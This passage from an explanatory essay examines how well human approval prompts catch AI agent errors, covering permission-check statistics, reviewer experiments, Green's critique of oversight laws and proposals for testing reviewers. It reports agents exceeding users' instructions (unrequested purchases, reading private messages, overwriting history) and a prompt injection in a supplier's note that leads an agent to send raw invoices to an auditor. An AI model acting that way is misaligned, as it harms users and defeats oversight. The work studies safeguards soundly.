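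These error rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping. The true figure for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Classifying actions by their consequences, such as deletion or payment, is probably easier than judging whether the user wanted them.

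Even sorting tools by their consequences produces errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort agents' tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. When a rule forbade a whole category, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in that category.

### What usage figures can and can't show

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone doesn't establish this, because if only one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was to refuse them.

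Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Plans come up less often and concern what users want done, which they understand well. Some of the rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another method, so 39% isn't an error-catching rate, but it does show that the same users are willing to say no.

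Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly any code. A company that requires approval of every action may therefore get less approval than it thinks unless it prevents employees from changing the settings.

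On Anthropic's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats such figures as an upper limit, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although a complex task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

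In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested whether better information helps reviewers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

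Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
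| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen showed, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Its advantage over the plain log may be due to chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The larger drop, from 55% with a short description to 32.5% with the log, is more convincing. Reviewers evidently need the original instruction and the history, but many approval prompts show neither.

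Outside the laboratory, harmful requests are much rarer. If a clerk used the fourth screen to review 200 requests a day, one of them harmful, and refused legitimate requests at the volunteers' rate, about 28 legitimate requests would be refused daily. In practice, the clerk would probably learn that nearly every request is fine and approve more, including more of the harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how often violations occur.

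In Yan's experiment, which is closer to everyday use, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of these actions and spent about eight seconds on each request.

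A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, which included all seven that went too far. They blocked 54% of those, and the difference from the first group could easily be chance. Cutting the requests almost in half therefore didn't noticeably improve people's judgment, although 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of these actions. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others.

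Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. They approved about a third of the other actions that went too far.

Better presentation can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In the third, a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident in the wrong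 answer with the new screen than with the old one.

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The third study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Its result on confidence also differs from that of Hossain and colleagues, whose reviewers judged their own accuracy somewhat better with the fourth screen than with the log. That screen linked its statement to the recorded events, so reviewers could check it.

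None of these participants was responsible for real money or records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual work.

### Green's argument and the reply to it

Some critics think requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee software used in government. Most of the evidence he reviewed, which concerned older scoring software, suggested that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and explanations can increase their trust even when the software is wrong. Police in London, for instance, believed matches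 from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

Green also objects that such rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can praise its software for being more accurate than people, then answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to put such a system into use, so they were more responsible than the officers who followed it.

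One reply is that review works better when it is well designed, and Green partly accepts this. He mentions experiments in which people made better decisions when they had to reach a preliminary judgment before seeing the software's suggestion. Hossain and colleagues' results also support this reply, since better information cut harmful approvals by more than half.

Agents also differ from the software that Green studied. He argues that people struggle to check a system that predicts better than they do. But judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions often depends on what the user wanted, and the user knows that best. Green's doubts therefore apply more strongly to a recruiter who checks a model's ranking of applicants than to a user who decides whether an agent may delete some e-mails.

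Better review doesn't answer Green's objection about blame. Even if reviewers catch three-quarters of harmful actions, somebody has to answer for the rest, and the company decided how many requests the reviewers had to handle and what their screens showed. Europe's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have training and authority, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training. He would make an agency justify using the system at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. A private company could at least show evidence that its oversight works.

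### When approval works and when it is a formality

Taken together, the evidence suggests that approval is most useful when:

- the person knows what the right answer is, or can check it without relying on the agent's account;
- the request shows the original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps;
- requests are few enough for the person to read them;
- the person can refuse without missing a target or having to redo the whole job.

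The doctors in Utah's prescription pilot seem to have had at least some of these advantages. They asked for more information on 9% of the renewals the system recommended, so they were not approving every recommendation automatically. That figure doesn't show how many errors they missed.

Approval becomes a formality when a reviewer faces hundreds of routine requests, sees only the agent's summary, or has a quota that leaves no time to investigate. A recruiter who has to confirm 300 rejections in a morning has little time to examine each one, despite having full authority to change any of them.

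Adding a second reviewer helps less than it appears to, because both reviewers may miss the same well-disguised request, and each may count on the other to be careful. If each misses 30% of harmful requests, 9% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, and more if they tend to miss the same ones. A second sign-off, like the one Amazon introduced for production access after the Kiro incident, helps most when the second person checks different evidence.

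Software can also take over the cases that don't need judgment. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracked where an agent's files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rules or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person instead of blocking them.

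### An experiment for a particular job

A shop could test whether approval catches refund errors by planting some among the requests its own clerks review. Some planted requests would pay the wrong customer, and others would refuse a valid claim. The payment system would block the planted refunds even if a clerk approved them. The clerks would know that tests take place, but not which requests are tests.

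The shop would randomly assign each clerk to see the agent's recommendation with a short summary, see it with the full evidence, or decide before seeing it. The shop should also run the planted requests through its permissions and automated checks with no clerk involved. It needs that comparison to tell how many errors the clerks catch that the software would have missed.

A test of whether human approval catches errors also has to count the good requests that clerks refuse. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which had three experts grade 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, counted it as a success when the person in charge declined to publish because of a design flaw. This makes sense for research, where a false finding can be worse than none. But by that measure alone, a reviewer who refused everything would never fail, even though a shop that refused every refund would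 soon lose its customers.

Planted errors should be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something, so the experiment has to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 50%, the shop needs about 90 planted errors in each arrangement. If one request in 200 is a test, that means 18,000 requests per arrangement, or two weeks' work for nine clerks each handling 200 requests a day. Differences between clerks would increase the number needed.

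For rare work, such as repairing a production database, a company could test its engineers by having them review an agent's proposed repairs to a copy of the system, after planting destructive commands in some of them. The engineers would know it was a drill and would probably be more alert than usual. If they still missed many of the destructive commands, the company shouldn't rely on their approval to protect the real database.
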